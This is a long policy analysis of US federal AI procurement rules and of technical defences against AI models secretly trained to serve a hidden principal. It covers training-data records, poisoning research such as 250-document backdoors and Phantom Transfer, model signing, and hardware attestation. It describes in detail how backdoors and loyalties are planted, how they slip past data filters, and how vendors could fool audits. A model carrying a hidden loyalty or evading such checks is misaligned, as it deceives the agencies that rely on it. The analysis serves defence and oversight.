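The main contractor must vet its AI subcontractors. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it can collect their attestations and existing security certificates to show that they can handle government data. These documents contain little information about how the model was trained. The contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours of "actual knowledge", so it may not have to report a violation that its supplier never disclosed to it.

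The foreign-control terms address one party to which an AI could plausibly be secretly loyal, a foreign government. In March GSA proposed banning any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for models that a US company develops and operates. It also barred entities under the influence of adversary governments from developing or operating the core components. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a similar preference in the final version and reports that contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

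This makes it harder for a foreign state to put a model into federal offices by owning the company that makes it. It does not address a foreign state that poisons the public text used to train models or recruits an employee of an American developer. An American chief executive who gave a model a secret loyalty would also meet every criterion. The disclosure rule should reveal versions that a company openly adapted for a foreign regulator, but presumably not a secret agreement to help a foreign intelligence service.

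Change notices help most against honest mistakes. Thirty days' warning before a contractor replaces a model gives the agency time to test the new one. But someone who swaps in a copy with a secret loyalty won't send a notice, and the published accounts of the clause describe no technical check for detecting the swap. The incident rule has a similar gap. It covers security incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A summary that omits three intercepts arguably damages the integrity of that data, but a vendor could call it an ordinary error.

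The clause also affects what evidence survives. Contractors must preserve evidence for 90 days after an incident. GSA's March definition of government data expressly included logs and metadata, so the government would have owned them. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final definition of model outputs excludes them. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete any version of the model that it fine-tuned for the government, and its backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. If someone discovers a loyalty in that version a month later, the contractor may already have deleted the evidence, as the clause requires.

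The right to test is the most valuable part of the March draft. The government could run automated tests on the system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time, using its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret. This would address the risk that an audit examines one model while the vendor serves another. The final clause would let the government assess bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency could test for favouritism towards particular ministers, companies or executives without any new rule.

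But such tests are still black-box audits, which did badly against the loyalties Lamerton and Roger planted. The March draft also had the contractor provide the tools and interfaces for the tests. A dishonest contractor might recognise test requests that don't look like ordinary work and send them to a model without the secret loyalty.

A separate provision on "traceability" requires the contractor to make a summary of the recorded steps available if a system reasons in steps, searches documents or acts as an agent. MeriTalk notes that the provision does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. A model that read all the intercepts and left three out while writing its summary might record no step at which it did so, in which case the provision would not catch the omission.

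### The objections, and what GSA changed

The neutrality rules drew some of the sharpest criticism. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors whose output they disliked. The June draft had barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other settings. GSA dropped that ban and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, though the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content.

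Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording left officials less room, though still some, to force a political agenda on vendors. They have a point, but the ban GSA removed was also the only part of the clause that named ways to plant a loyalty. A narrower ban, on undisclosed training or instructions that favour any person, company or state, would have kept that protection without requiring anyone to decide what counts as ideological.

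"Reasonable efforts" is also a weak standard against secret loyalties, because a company can truthfully say it made reasonable efforts to build an objective model even if a rogue employee poisoned the post-training data.

Many agencies buy models through a reseller or as part of a larger product, and Vought acknowledged in M-26-04 that what these sellers can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to help. A small reseller has little leverage over a large AI company, yet GSA holds it responsible for a model that it neither built nor controls. GSA eased the burden in September by narrowing the scope and flowdown of its requirements. It also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. These changes help small firms but do not give them more information about how the developer trained the model.

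The clause is hardest to apply to open models, which anyone can download. A model's developer may have no contract with the company that sells it to the government, and so no reason to send notices or sign attestations. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the possible exclusion of open-source AI was among the main complaints in the August comments from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia.

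GSA responded by exempting contractors from passing the foreign-control terms down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can inspect published training data. But GSA does not appear to require that anyone has done so, and a foreign developer could publish poisoned data that looks harmless. M-26-04 goes further and exempts any model that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still examine such models before using them.

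### The Defense Department

In October 2026 the Defense Department issued guidance for applying Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04. MeriTalk reports that the guidance provides standard language for solicitations and contracts, and that officials can ask for more information about training and safeguards when the intended use is riskier. Components of the department may adapt the language to each purchase. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but the guidance sets no department-wide deadline for implementation.

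Its main addition is a procedure for disputed outputs. If the department sends written notice that an output appears to break the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond. The summarising model would keep producing summaries for those three weeks unless the department stopped using it. The period starts only after someone has noticed a problem, which is difficult when the problem is an omission.

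The department's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that the government can cut off a vendor for reasons unrelated to hidden behaviour. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began when the department demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On that account, the dispute was about terms of use that both sides could read, so the ban is not evidence that Claude had a secret loyalty.

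GSA's March draft contained similar terms. It would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. By June GSA had limited the licence to the work defined in the contract but kept the bar on refusals. These terms give the government more control over what a model will openly do, but no way to tell whether the model has been trained to serve someone else.

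### The rules against the chain of claims

Of the six claims, the rules mostly address those about behaviour and updates. Since 2025 they have required very little information about how the model's weights were produced. A dash in the table means that the main text of the memorandum, or the published accounts of the final GSA clause, contain no specific check.

| Claim | M-24-18 (defunct) | M-25-21 and M-25-22 | M-26-04 | GSA clause, final version |
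|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer used the declared data | Training logs and data provenance, mostly optional | Data summary for high-impact AI; provenance records encouraged | Data card, if the vendor has one | – |
| 2. Training ran as declared | Logs detailed enough to reproduce it, optional | – | Summary of training; more detail if the agency asks | Disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
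| 3. The weights came out of that run | Training documents and model artefacts, where practicable | – | – | – |
| 4. The running model is the delivered one | – | – | System prompts, if the agency asks | Tests of the system, but no comparison of weights |
| 5. It behaves as specified | Tests on the agency's own data | Tests on the agency's own data, or by the vendor | Vendor's bias tests, if the agency asks; user reports | Automated government tests |
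| 6. This stays true after updates | Notice of new features; rollback as an option | Notice and rollback encouraged | Updated disclosures, for agencies to consider | 30 days' notice of material changes |

No rule now in force appears to require vendors to provide a full record of the training data, or a hash of the weights that an agency could check against the model it is using. An agency that wants either must negotiate its own contract term with the vendor. M-24-18, which is no longer in force, would at least have given the agency's contracting officer official guidance to cite.

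White-box access has become harder to demand. Young's 2024 memorandum favoured letting agencies review trained models, while M-26-04 discourages agencies from demanding weights. GSA's June draft went further by exempting contractors from disclosing weights, source code or trade secrets. Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their weights, because they could lose much of their business if a copy were stolen. But without the weights, an examiner can run only a black-box audit.

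The rules do not require a search for hidden triggers. M-26-04 mentions red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but as a protection against biased output. GSA's right to test "other factors" is broad enough to cover triggers and favoured principals, so an agency could test for them under its existing contract. It would have to write the tests itself and find staff who know how to do so.

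## Asking for training-data records and checking them

Federal rules leave training-data records to each agency's contracts, so the wording of those contracts matters. An agency that asks for "documentation of training data" will probably get something like the "diverse datasets" description in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. A useful record lets an examiner choose any document in the training set, see where it came from and who changed it, and read the original.

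### What a usable record contains

The record starts with a manifest, a list of every file in the training set. For text from the web, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable source address and a timestamp. The manifest also needs a hash of each file as the developer downloaded it, because web pages change. Without the hash, an examiner who visits the address a year later and finds a harmless page might not know that the developer had downloaded a different, poisoned version.

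The next record to request is a log of every filter and transformation. Developers remove duplicates and spam, strip formatting and cut long documents into pieces, and each step changes the files. The log should give each file's hash before and after each step and the version of the program that made the change. An examiner can then run the same program on the same file and check that the result matches. If poisoned data turns up later, the log also helps investigators find the step where it got in.

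Much training text is now synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each example. The record should also include the model's full prompt and settings, for reasons explained below in the discussion of Phantom Transfer.

The record needs protection. Write-once storage lets staff add entries but not alter old ones, so an insider can't remove evidence later, though they can still enter something false at the start. If every change to the data needs two people's approval, the insider also has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Neither measure protects much against an executive who can give orders to both people. The agency can limit that risk with little effort by having the vendor send it a hash of the whole record every week during training. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if anyone rewrites an entry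 later, the record will no longer match it.

### Existing formats and guidance

Software buyers already use bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models and datasets. A vendor could use either to list its datasets with their suppliers, versions and hashes. But such a list usually describes whole datasets. A matching hash would show that a set of conversations had not changed since it was listed, but not whether 250 of them were poisoned from the start. An agency could use one of these formats for the top level of the record and ask separately for the log of individual documents. Data cards, which federal agencies already request, are even less useful.

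The US National Security Agency and partner agencies have published guidance on AI data security that recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance tracking. Vendors can ignore this guidance unless a contract requires them to follow it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that protection against tampering lags behind protection against theft. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping model weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent that sets security levels for protecting models from tampering. They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security levels for this purpose.

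### What an examiner can do with the record

A manifest makes undeclared data easier to expose because it commits the vendor to an exact total. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the training logs show that the run processed more tokens than the manifest accounts for, including declared repeats, the vendor has to explain the difference. The count must be exact because a harmful addition can be tiny. Even if the totals match, separate checks on the training run are needed to prove that the vendor used the declared data.

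Examiners can also search the data for poison. Banerjee and Aarne think looking for the source of one specific bad behaviour is easier than filtering out poison in general, because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. For example, the agency's examiner could pull out every post-training conversation that mentions a foreign minister and read those first. Lamerton and Roger found poisoned conversations by having another model rate samples of their training data, but precision fell as they diluted the poison.

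Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that developers plant known malicious samples to see whether the filters catch them. An outside examiner could do this without warning the engineers, then check whether the log records each sample's arrival and removal. If a sample reached the filters but isn't in the log, the log is incomplete. This is a good test because a dishonest vendor can't forge the entries in advance.

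Investigators can use the record to trace the cause of an incident, such as the reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne describe it as a successful attack, citing an account that Pliny the Liberator co-wrote. Anyone could have read the text in the public code repositories, but only DeepSeek could confirm that those files passed its filters and entered its training set. Without a manifest, outsiders have to infer the poisoning from the model's behaviour, which might have another cause. An investigator who had one could look up the repositories' addresses in it and compare the hashes.

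### How little poison is enough

The amount of poisoned data a filter can safely miss depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier research assumed a share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power, and the rest on about 10 or 40. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

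The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

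The experiments with 250 documents trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. They therefore do not show that 250 documents can give a frontier model a secret loyalty. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the 250-document finding holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that complexity matters a lot. They taught a model to recite one fixed sentence on cue with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but training a narrow loyalty took about 60,000.

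Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a web page into the training set, not the number of documents, because anyone who could get one page in could make it longer. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. That is more than a thousand times the share that worked on the 13-billion-weight models.

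Banerjee and Aarne used the 250-document result to work out how accurate a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, which at 20 tokens per weight would train on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that the attacker needs 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each to survive, and that the filter catches 99.9% of poison. Since only one poisoned token in a thousand gets through, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as many:

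250 × 1,150 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287.5 million tokens

287.5 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029% of the corpus

If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens. The poisoned documents in the experiments actually averaged 1,680 tokens. Using that figure raises the first result to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%, which barely changes the conclusion.

The calculation's assumptions matter more. It applies the 250-document result to a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. It assumes the filter works equally well against all poison, but an attacker who had studied the filter could write text that passes more often. It also assumes, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, that the filter never removes clean text. If the filter wrongly removed 0.1% of clean text, it would remove 100 billion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones, and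 fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the removed tokens would be poison. An examiner reading the removed text at random would probably give up before finding any poison.

Even so, the filter makes the attack much easier to notice. The attacker has to place about 250,000 documents instead of 250, and the filter catches all but about 250 of them. If those documents share a trigger phrase, an examiner could find it by looking for phrases that are unusually common among the rejected documents. This only works if the developer keeps the rejected text, so the contract should require it.

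### Attacks that leave nothing suspicious to read

A filter can only catch poisoned examples that look different from ordinary data. Researchers have published several attacks in which each training example looks harmless.

Cloud and colleagues reported **subliminal learning** in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often picked up the teacher's preference. In their experiments, this worked when both models came from the same base model.

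The effect may be too fragile to be much use to an attacker. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in about 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

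The effect also occurs with ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in faithful paraphrases, where the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference.

Several papers since then have looked for a defence:

- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method called STIFLE and reports that it can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance. The paper also demonstrates subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks, all with animal preferences.
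- Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked at the direction in which each example pushes the student's weights. When they planted a bias by altering the teacher's internal activations, those directions correlated with the alteration. They consider this promising for auditing data, but the examiner would need the model's weights as well as the data.
- *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) considers data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples responsible. It concludes that attribution does not filter out subliminal learning reliably.

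Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, in which a model can learn both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from examples that contain neither. An examiner who searched the data for the foreign minister's name might therefore find nothing. In related work from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on facts about Hitler, and it took on a Hitler persona.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues had some success with two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. A language model told exactly what to look for caught every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. An examiner who didn't know the attacker's aim would presumably do worse. A filter based on word frequencies caught every poisoned example in one dataset and none in the other.

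**Phantom Transfer.** This attack should worry buyers most, because it works between unrelated models and survives much stronger defences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) started from 52,000 everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. A teacher model answered them briefly while following a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed every answer in which they could detect the favouritism. One remaining example defines an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

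Models trained on these answers still became favourable to the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country.

| Target | Random 10% of data removed, as a control | Filtered by a model told exactly how the attack worked | Every answer paraphrased by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
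| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the training data. The main filters caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples and flagged clean ones at about the same rate. Another defence, a classifier they had trained on real poisoned samples, stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three. For comparison, models trained on clean answers rarely named the targets.

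Draganov and colleagues trained a model to like Reagan, and also built a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Both models only expressed preferences, so these results don't show that the same method could teach a model to protect a minister by leaving intercepts out of an intelligence summary.

The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the share didn't matter. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. Someone who slips a few hundred pages onto the web therefore can't use this attack on a large training set. The attacker has to supply a large part of a fine-tuning set, as an insider or a data contractor might, and a manifest would show where that part came from.

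### Which requirements change the odds

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that developers could still guard against hidden traits by tracking the data's provenance and testing the model that generated it. But testing that model would not have exposed Phantom Transfer, because the model was ordinary and the favouritism came from its instructions. The record therefore has to include the exact prompt behind each synthetic example, as well as the name of the model.

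A dishonest insider could record a false prompt, so the examiner should pick some examples at random and regenerate them. With the declared model, prompt, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), the new answers should match the stored ones almost exactly. Small numerical differences between computers will cause some mismatches, but a hidden instruction should cause many more. Comparing word frequencies would not be enough, because when Draganov and colleagues gave one filter a clean version of the dataset, it still caught only about 5% of the poison. They did not test regeneration, so its value against this attack is unproven.

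Forethought recommends extra caution with data generated midway through training. An attacker with access to the partly trained model could tailor innocent-looking examples to it. The company could refuse to add such data unless it had tracked and vetted the data's source.

These requirements differ a lot in how much they would hinder someone planting a loyalty:

| Requirement | Whom it hinders | What can still get through |
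|---|---|---|
| Description of the datasets, or a data card | Almost nobody | Nearly anything |
| Bill of materials with a hash for each dataset | Someone who alters a dataset after its listing | Poison already in the dataset |
| Source, date and hash for each document, with the originals kept | Someone who hides or misstates a source | Harmless-looking text from a declared source |
| Log of transformations, with rejected text kept | An outsider who floods the web with poison, or an insider who tampers with a filter | A small amount of poison that no filter catches |
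| Model, prompt, settings and seed for each synthetic example | An insider or contractor who uses a hidden instruction | A declared model that is itself loyal and passes its tests |
| Two-person approval, write-once storage and regular hashes sent to the agency | An insider working alone, or anyone who rewrites the record later | False entries that an executive orders from the start |

The fourth and fifth requirements are the most valuable additions to a normal contract because an examiner can test them by planting samples and regenerating examples. All the requirements lose most of their value if nobody checks a random sample of the records.

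### Reinforcement learning, trade secrets and copyright

Manifests usually omit reinforcement learning, a growing part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person, program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The answers don't exist when training starts, so a list of input files won't include them.

A loyalty could enter through the grader. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to summaries that leave out the minister, the model can learn to leave him out, even though no document in the manifest mentions him. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors by poisoning the human ratings used to train a grader model. Draganov and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether Phantom Transfer works with it.

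The record should therefore include the tasks, the grader's code or weights, any instructions it received, and a random sample of the answers with their scores. Examiners can then test the grader directly, for example by giving it pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they mention the minister and comparing the scores. This is easier than looking for the same preference in the finished model, because the grader produces a number for every answer and is less likely to conceal a preference.

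Vendors will object that these records contain trade secrets, and they also have a security reason to keep their choice of data hidden. Banerjee and Aarne advise companies to keep their filters secret from attackers, even if that means dividing the work between teams. They admit that dividing the work slows it down and leaves only a few people who understand the whole system. If the agency held a copy of the filters, attackers would have another place to steal them from. It would be safer for an examiner chosen by the agency to inspect the records on the vendor's premises, while the agency keeps only the hashes.

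Copyright gives vendors another reason to be vague. A complete manifest would list every copyrighted work the developer copied, and authors or publishers suing the company could ask a court to order the manifest's disclosure. A vendor might therefore prefer to delete the originals after training, which would leave an examiner with hashes and nothing to compare them against. The contract needs to require the vendor to keep the files while the agency uses the model and for some years afterwards. A confidentiality clause can limit who sees the files, but it may not stop a court from ordering their disclosure.

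If a vendor won't agree to all this for its whole training set, the agency could start with the post-training data, which is far smaller. The vendor made or bought much of it, so the copyright risk is probably lower. Post-training also gives an insider the most control over what the model learns.

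## Tying the running model to the declared training run

Someone could swap the model file after an honest training run, so even a perfect record of the training data doesn't show which model the agency is using. Guarding against a swap requires signatures that stay with the file from the training computers to the server, and reports from the server's chips about what they are running.

### Hashes and signatures

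A model file's hash changes if anyone alters a single weight, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. An agency that has the right hash from a source it trusts can therefore check its own copy by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

A digital signature shows who signed a hash. The signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A hacker who replaces the weights on a download site can also replace the hash posted beside them, but can't sign the new hash without the vendor's private key.

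A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, puts one signature on a list of all the files and their hashes. The signature sits in a separate file, so the vendor doesn't have to repackage the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The agency should ask the vendor to include the approved system prompt in the list.

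To verify the model, the agency's server checks the signature, hashes every file again and compares the results with the list. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte, which would take about 17 minutes to hash at a gigabyte a second. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends hashing very large files in portions, which can be processed in parallel.

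The agency must also specify whose signature it will accept, because an attacker can validly sign a poisoned model under another name. Sigstore, a signing service that works with OMS, ties each signature to an identity such as a company account and issues certificates that expire quickly. Long-lived keys are riskier because a thief can keep using them.

Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers download these models, but an agency that sends its intercepts to a vendor's online service receives no file to hash.

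### From the training cluster to the government server

Suppose the agency's contract requires a signature at every handover of the summarising model. The finished checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, would then pass through these steps:

| Step | Who signs | What the next party verifies | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training ends | The vendor's training service, at once | The release team checks the hashes before post-training | Poisoned data, or tampering during the run |
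| Post-training ends | The same service, listing the hashes of the checkpoint that went in and the one that came out | The release team checks that the first hash matches the signed pre-training checkpoint | Poisoned conversations in the declared data |
| The vendor releases the model | The release team, and the outside examiner who audited it | The cloud host checks that both signed the same hash | A loyalty that the audit missed |
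| The host prepares the model for its servers | The host, if it converts the file | The agency checks the new signature and its link to the approved file | A loyalty added during conversion |
| The server loads the model | Nobody | The server hashes the files just before loading them | Changes to the weights in memory afterwards |

The first signature needs to come at the end of training. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between then and publication. If only the release team signs, it could sign a tampered file without knowing. If the model was also signed when training ended, the release team would find that the hashes differ and that no approved stage accounts for the change.

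Hosts often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. This changes the hash, so the agency can no longer compare its file directly with the one the examiner signed. The host can sign a statement that it made the new file from the approved one, but the agency then has to trust the host. It would be better for the examiner to repeat the quantisation with the same program and settings and compare hashes, which should take far less computation than repeating the training.

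The signed list of hashes contains nothing about how the vendor made the files. Software companies use two other tools for that, and both can be applied to models.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for the record of how a program was built. The first build level requires a record to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps that engineers write. For a model, the build is the training run, so the third level would stop an engineer from writing a false record and signing it as the training service.

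A second tool, in-toto, checks the order of the steps and who carried them out. The agency could write a policy that only the training service may change the weights and that the examiner must sign after the last change. A model fine-tuned again after the audit would then fail the check. A developer writing as ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that OMS signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all be written as in-toto statements. One program could therefore check all of them before the server loads the model.

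Training is harder to record than an ordinary software build. Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no stable hash to check during the run, because the weights change at every update. Recording the weights, data and settings at each update would let an examiner trace every change, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. Without such a record, a signature at the end of training shows only that the training service vouched for the file.

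*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a research system from Intel Labs, tries to get better evidence by running each stage of building a model inside a protected part of the processor. Its software hashes everything that goes in and comes out, then signs a record of the hashes with a key generated in that protected area. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so an examiner can trace the finished model back to its data. A write-once log stores the records.

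Spoczynski and colleagues tested *Atlas* on fine-tuning small models, including BERT, a language model far smaller than a modern chatbot. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to training time. They acknowledge gaps in the attestation of graphics chips, which perform most of the computation in training large models, and leave support for training across many machines to future work. *Atlas* would also accurately record a training run on poisoned data.

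### What the chips can attest

Hardware attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how this divides trust among the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, and the customer, who controls the data. In the agency's case, these could be a cloud provider, Intel and the agency itself.

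A server for a large model needs protection on both its main processor and its graphics chips (GPUs). On a system with Intel and NVIDIA chips, the processor signs a measurement, in effect a hash, of the software loaded when the protected machine starts. The GPU signs a separate report on its identity and firmware (its built-in control software). According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after these reports pass verification.

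The chipmakers hold the root keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself. Intel has a separate chain for its processors. An agency that relies on both reports therefore has to trust both companies.

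The weights usually load after the software starts, so the processor's initial measurement may not include them. To confirm which weights answer its queries, a remote agency would need to:

1. Send a fresh random number and require it in the signed reports, so that the operator can't replay old ones.
2. Check both certificate chains, and check that the software's hash matches a serving program that its examiner has read and built from source.
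3. Make sure that this program hashes the weights as it loads them and refuses any file other than the approved one.
4. Encrypt its requests with a key that exists only inside the protected area and that the report identifies. Otherwise the operator could show the agency one machine and send its requests to another.

If the operator skipped the third step, it could produce a flawless report for a server running a secretly loyal model. The approved program must also fix the system prompt so that the operator can't change it.

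*AEX* (2026) proposes a signed record that ties each answer from an online model to the request that produced it. If an analyst found that a summary had dropped three intercepts, the record could show whether something between the agency and the service had altered the request or the answer. The agency would still need hardware attestation to verify which weights were running.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) observes that this method replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware maker. That is useful if the agency suspects the vendor. Without this method, the user of an online service must rely mainly on the provider's word and on statistical tests of the answers.

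### Speed and scale

For a model that fits on one GPU, the slowdown is usually small. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), earlier tests on Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100, showed near-normal speed when most of the work was computation and a larger slowdown when the system moved a lot of data. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work that found overheads below 10% for models such as Llama 2 on Intel processors.

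Larger models need several GPUs, and the H100 protects a model less well when it is split across them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so secure traffic between GPUs has to go through the main processor. NVIDIA's other solution for Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, was to give one customer the whole group of connected GPUs and treat the links between them as private.

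Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the direct links. On its B300 systems, a customer can have a protected group of up to eight GPUs while other customers use the rest. But the host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs, and the customer can check only the link state visible from inside its own protected machine.

If a model needs more than one such group, the agency would need valid reports from every machine involved, plus encryption on the network between them. Training a frontier model can involve thousands of GPUs over months, so an 8% overhead measured on BERT is a poor guide to the overhead of attesting such a run. Attesting a server that runs the finished model is much closer to practical use than attesting the run that produced it.

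### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these protections. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) worked on current servers with DDR5. It used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys behind Intel's attestation, which made it possible to forge reports. It also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, while running the work without protection.

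The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations. An Intel spokesman told Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that full protection would require significant cost trade-offs. Nvidia told him that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs. But Goodin also found that Nvidia had claimed its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers." An agency should therefore ask for the formal list of attacks that a product is designed to resist rather than rely on its marketing.

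The attacks require physical access to a server and control of its operating system, so they are of little use to a foreign hacker working only over the network. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The attacks matter much more if the suspect runs the data centre. A vendor's executive who wanted to serve the agency a secretly loyal model could order staff to tamper with the company's own machines, then send the agency forged reports. A foreign service could recruit a technician to do the same. Goodin adds that a government might legally compel a cloud provider to attack its own servers.

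A remote customer can't rule this out from the reports alone. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the server is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from processors known to be in one. An agency could have an inspector record the identity of each chip in the server room and reject reports from any others. Keeping the server in a government building would protect it from the vendor's staff, but not from an official who controlled access to it.

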